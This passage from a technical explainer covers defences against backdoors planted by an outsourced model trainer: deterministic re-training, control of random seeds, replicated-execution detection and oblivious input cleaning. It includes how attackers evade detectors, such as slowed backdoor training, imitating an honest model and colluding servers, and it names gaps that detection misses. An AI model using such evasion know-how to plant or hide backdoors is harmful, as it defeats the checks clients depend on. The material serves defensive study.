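
The method works only if honest trainers get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary hardware does not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, $(1000+4)+4$ gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while $1000+(4+4)$ gives 1010. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every machine add in the same order. It made training a language model with 1 billion parameters 67% slower on an A100 graphics chip, and 374% slower on a smaller, older chip. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion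 parameters took 126% longer.

Using two trainers, each at 67% more than the cost of an ordinary run, would cost the bank about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run, far less than a zero-knowledge proof. But the library worked only on single graphics chips at 32-bit precision. Companies usually train large models on many chips at once, often at lower precision.

*EigenAI* (2026) combines re-running with sealed hardware, but only to check a finished model's answers. When an answer is disputed, several sealed machines recompute it and vote on whether it matches exactly. This could show whether a provider is running the model it promised, but not whether someone trained that model honestly.

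### Who chooses the random numbers

A firm can run the agreed algorithm faithfully and still hide a backdoor in the random numbers, as in the cosine construction. Neither a proof of training nor a re-run with the same numbers would expose it.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The simplest is for the client to supply the random numbers along with the data. In Verde, for example, the client specifies the starting weights. The client can send one short random seed instead of millions of numbers and require the trainer to expand it with a fixed formula. It should send the seed only after the trainer has committed to everything else, since a trainer that knows the seed in advance could choose other settings to suit it.

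The second remedy is for the trainer to prove that it drew the numbers properly. For example, it could derive them by a fixed formula from a public number that nobody could have predicted. If the trainer could pick the public number, it could try many and keep the one it liked best.

In the third, several servers draw the numbers together. Suppose three servers need a random digit. They choose 3, 8 and 6, which add up to 17, and keep the last digit, 7. If at least one server chooses at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the others do. This works only if no server sees the others' digits before choosing its own, so each server first publishes a commitment to its digit and reveals the digit later. The rules must also cover a server that withholds its digit to avoid a particular outcome.

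With any of these remedies, the firm would have to search for a key like everyone else, so it would lose the advantage that the white-box constructions for random layers depend on.

Goldwasser and colleagues stress that verified training helps only when the client buys only computing power. The bank in the original example needed more than that, because it also lacked the staff to build a model. If the firm cleans the records, designs the network and picks the settings, a proof shows only that the firm followed its own plan. A firm that invented applicants with grant income while supposedly cleaning the data could still prove that it trained correctly on the poisoned set.

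### Comparing several trainers

Verde needs honest trainers to produce identical results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) instead allows honest results to vary and tests whether backdoored ones vary more. The client sends the whole job to a primary server and divides the run into shorter stretches. For some stretches, it also sends the current model to several other servers to do the same training.

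The client then measures how differently the returned models behave by hiding parts of some reference pictures and recording how each model's answers change. The main tests used 16 servers. Eight were honest, and each of the others planted its own backdoor. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and in 28 of these both models come from honest servers. The client looks for the 28 pairwise distances that lie closest together, then tests statistically whether a given server's distances fit that group.

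Across 15 runs with different settings, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. It caught all 120 dishonest servers, and its one mistake was flagging an honest server early in training. In a smaller test on news articles, it classified all five servers correctly, including two dishonest ones.

Attackers who knew about the method did not defeat it. When they trained more slowly on the backdoor, their weights stayed close to the honest ones, so comparing weights missed the backdoor, but comparing the models' behaviour still detected it. They also trained an honest model themselves and made the backdoored one imitate it on the reference pictures. This brought the two models closer, but not as close as two honest models are to each other.

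The bank can save money by checking fewer stretches. If a run has 45 stretches and the bank repeats 9 of them on each of four extra servers, the extra work is 80% of the original run. An attacker that plants a backdoor in one stretch has a 20% chance of being caught. Its chance of success is below 80%, because a backdoor planted early may fade before training ends.

Jia and colleagues assume that the dishonest servers do not cooperate and that each uses a different backdoor. Otherwise, the dishonest models could form a tight group of their own. In one test, three servers each returned five models, and the dishonest server's five were identical. The client still identified that server because two-thirds of the models were honest. If at least half of the models had shared one backdoor, the method could have made many mistakes. The usual statistical test also needs about six honest servers,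 however many there are in total.

The tests did not include a backdoor hidden only in random draws, and the method would probably miss one. Suppose the primary server draws the cosine vectors, and training never changes them. The other servers receive the current model, which already contains those vectors, train it honestly and return similar results. Jia and colleagues' tests also suggest this, because honest servers still looked honest when they continued training a model that already had a backdoor at the start of a stretch.

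Having every server draw its own vectors would not help. Comparing the servers' models is an efficient test, and the bank could produce the honest models itself by running the agreed procedure. If the comparison reliably picked out the server with the cosine backdoor, it would contradict the proof that no efficient test can detect this backdoor.

The method lets the client close this gap by choosing the starting weights, but a trainer could still exploit random choices made later in training. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by choosing which genuine pictures to show the network and when. Jia and colleagues expect the updates from such an attack to stand out from ordinary ones, but they did not test this.

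### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot check the training can change how it uses the model. It could average the model's scores over many noisy copies of each application, as described earlier. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the noise in every field is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Changing an application by a distance $r$ then moves the average by at most

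$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A change of $\sigma/10$ moves the average by at most 0.04, but a change of $2\sigma$ can move it by 0.68. The bank therefore has to know roughly how large the backdoor's change is before it can choose the noise.

Noise also does not correct an error shared by all nearby inputs. The firm could plant false scores for one favoured applicant and for every similar application. Nearly all the noisy copies would then get false scores, so their average would be false too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and propose querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

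The two-input loan model shows how. The honest score of the applicant at $(4,3)$ is 14, but suppose the firm has planted a score of −1 there and nearby. The bank picks two random points on a straight line from $(4,3)$, say $(2,2)$ and $(0,1)$, and gets scores of 4 and −6. The three points are equally spaced, so if the true rule is linear the score at $(4,3)$ must be

$$2\cdot 4-(-6)=14.$$

The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median, in case some of the points also have planted scores. It never runs the model on the favoured applicant's data, and it does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

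The bank knows only that the model is accurate on typical inputs, so each of the two points, taken alone, has to look like a randomly drawn input. Picking points uniformly along the line would not achieve this. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one random point in a million lies within half the radius of the centre, but half the points picked uniformly along a line from the centre do. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore favour points farther out.

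This makes the cleaned score less accurate, because the two points are far from the applicant and close to each other, so small errors in their scores grow when the bank extends the line. In the basic version, the model's typical scores must be $20n$ times as accurate as the cleaned score, where $n$ is the number of fields. With 20 fields, that is a factor of 400. The firm can still decide where the score falls within the remaining margin, which may be enough to change the decision for an applicant close to the boundary. A second version amplifies errors less and removes any systematic bias, provided an attacker does not control the noise in the true labels.

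Goldwasser and colleagues also cover rules that are close to a polynomial, although errors then grow much faster with the degree. Another of their methods works for rules such as shallow decision trees on yes-or-no fields. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of fields matter, then uses fresh data to estimate how much each one matters. This produces a complete new model that hardly depends on how the firm tampered with the old one.

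These guarantees hold only for certain kinds of data. The method for linear rules assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, and loan applications are not. It would also miss the weight of −100 on grant income, because that model is perfectly linear and extending a line through applications with different amounts of grant income gives exactly the score the firm wants. A bank whose true rule is nearly linear could also fit its own model to its records, although this would take more data than the cleaning method.

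### Which trainer each check stops

| Check | Passive trainer | Active trainer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the finished model | not stopped | many known backdoors found | new or undetectable backdoors |
| All training in sealed hardware | cannot see the weights, or any records it did not prepare | stopped if the program, data and random numbers are sound | trust in the chip maker, physical leaks |
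| Training on encrypted data | cannot see records or weights | not stopped | very slow |
| Proof of training | not stopped | stopped if the client fixes the data, procedure and random numbers | cost |
| Re-running disputed steps | not stopped | stopped under the same conditions if one trainer is honest | trainers that cheat together |
| Random numbers the trainer cannot choose | not stopped | only backdoors in the random draws stopped | needs a check on the rest of the run |
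| Comparing several trainers | not stopped | caught in nearly all tests | cooperation, random draws |
| Noise added to inputs | small changes stopped | small changes stopped | larger changes, planted errors |
| Cleaning with distant queries | not stopped | stopped for some simple rules | assumptions about the data |

A passive trainer passes every check on the procedure because it follows the procedure. A proof of training can verify what the firm computed, but not that it deleted its copies of the records and weights afterwards. Hiring more trainers increases this risk. In the 16-server test, every server received the training data and at least one version of the model, so all 16 could later prepare evasion attacks.

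As with Hospital A, the bank can only protect against a passive trainer by limiting the trainer's access or adding defences at deployment. It could combine these with checks on the procedure. For example, it could hire two trainers and require both to work inside sealed hardware with the bank's random seed. Neither could then read the weights, and the bank could compare their results. But if the bank later publishes the model or gives the trainers a copy, it has to rely on hardening and checking the applications.
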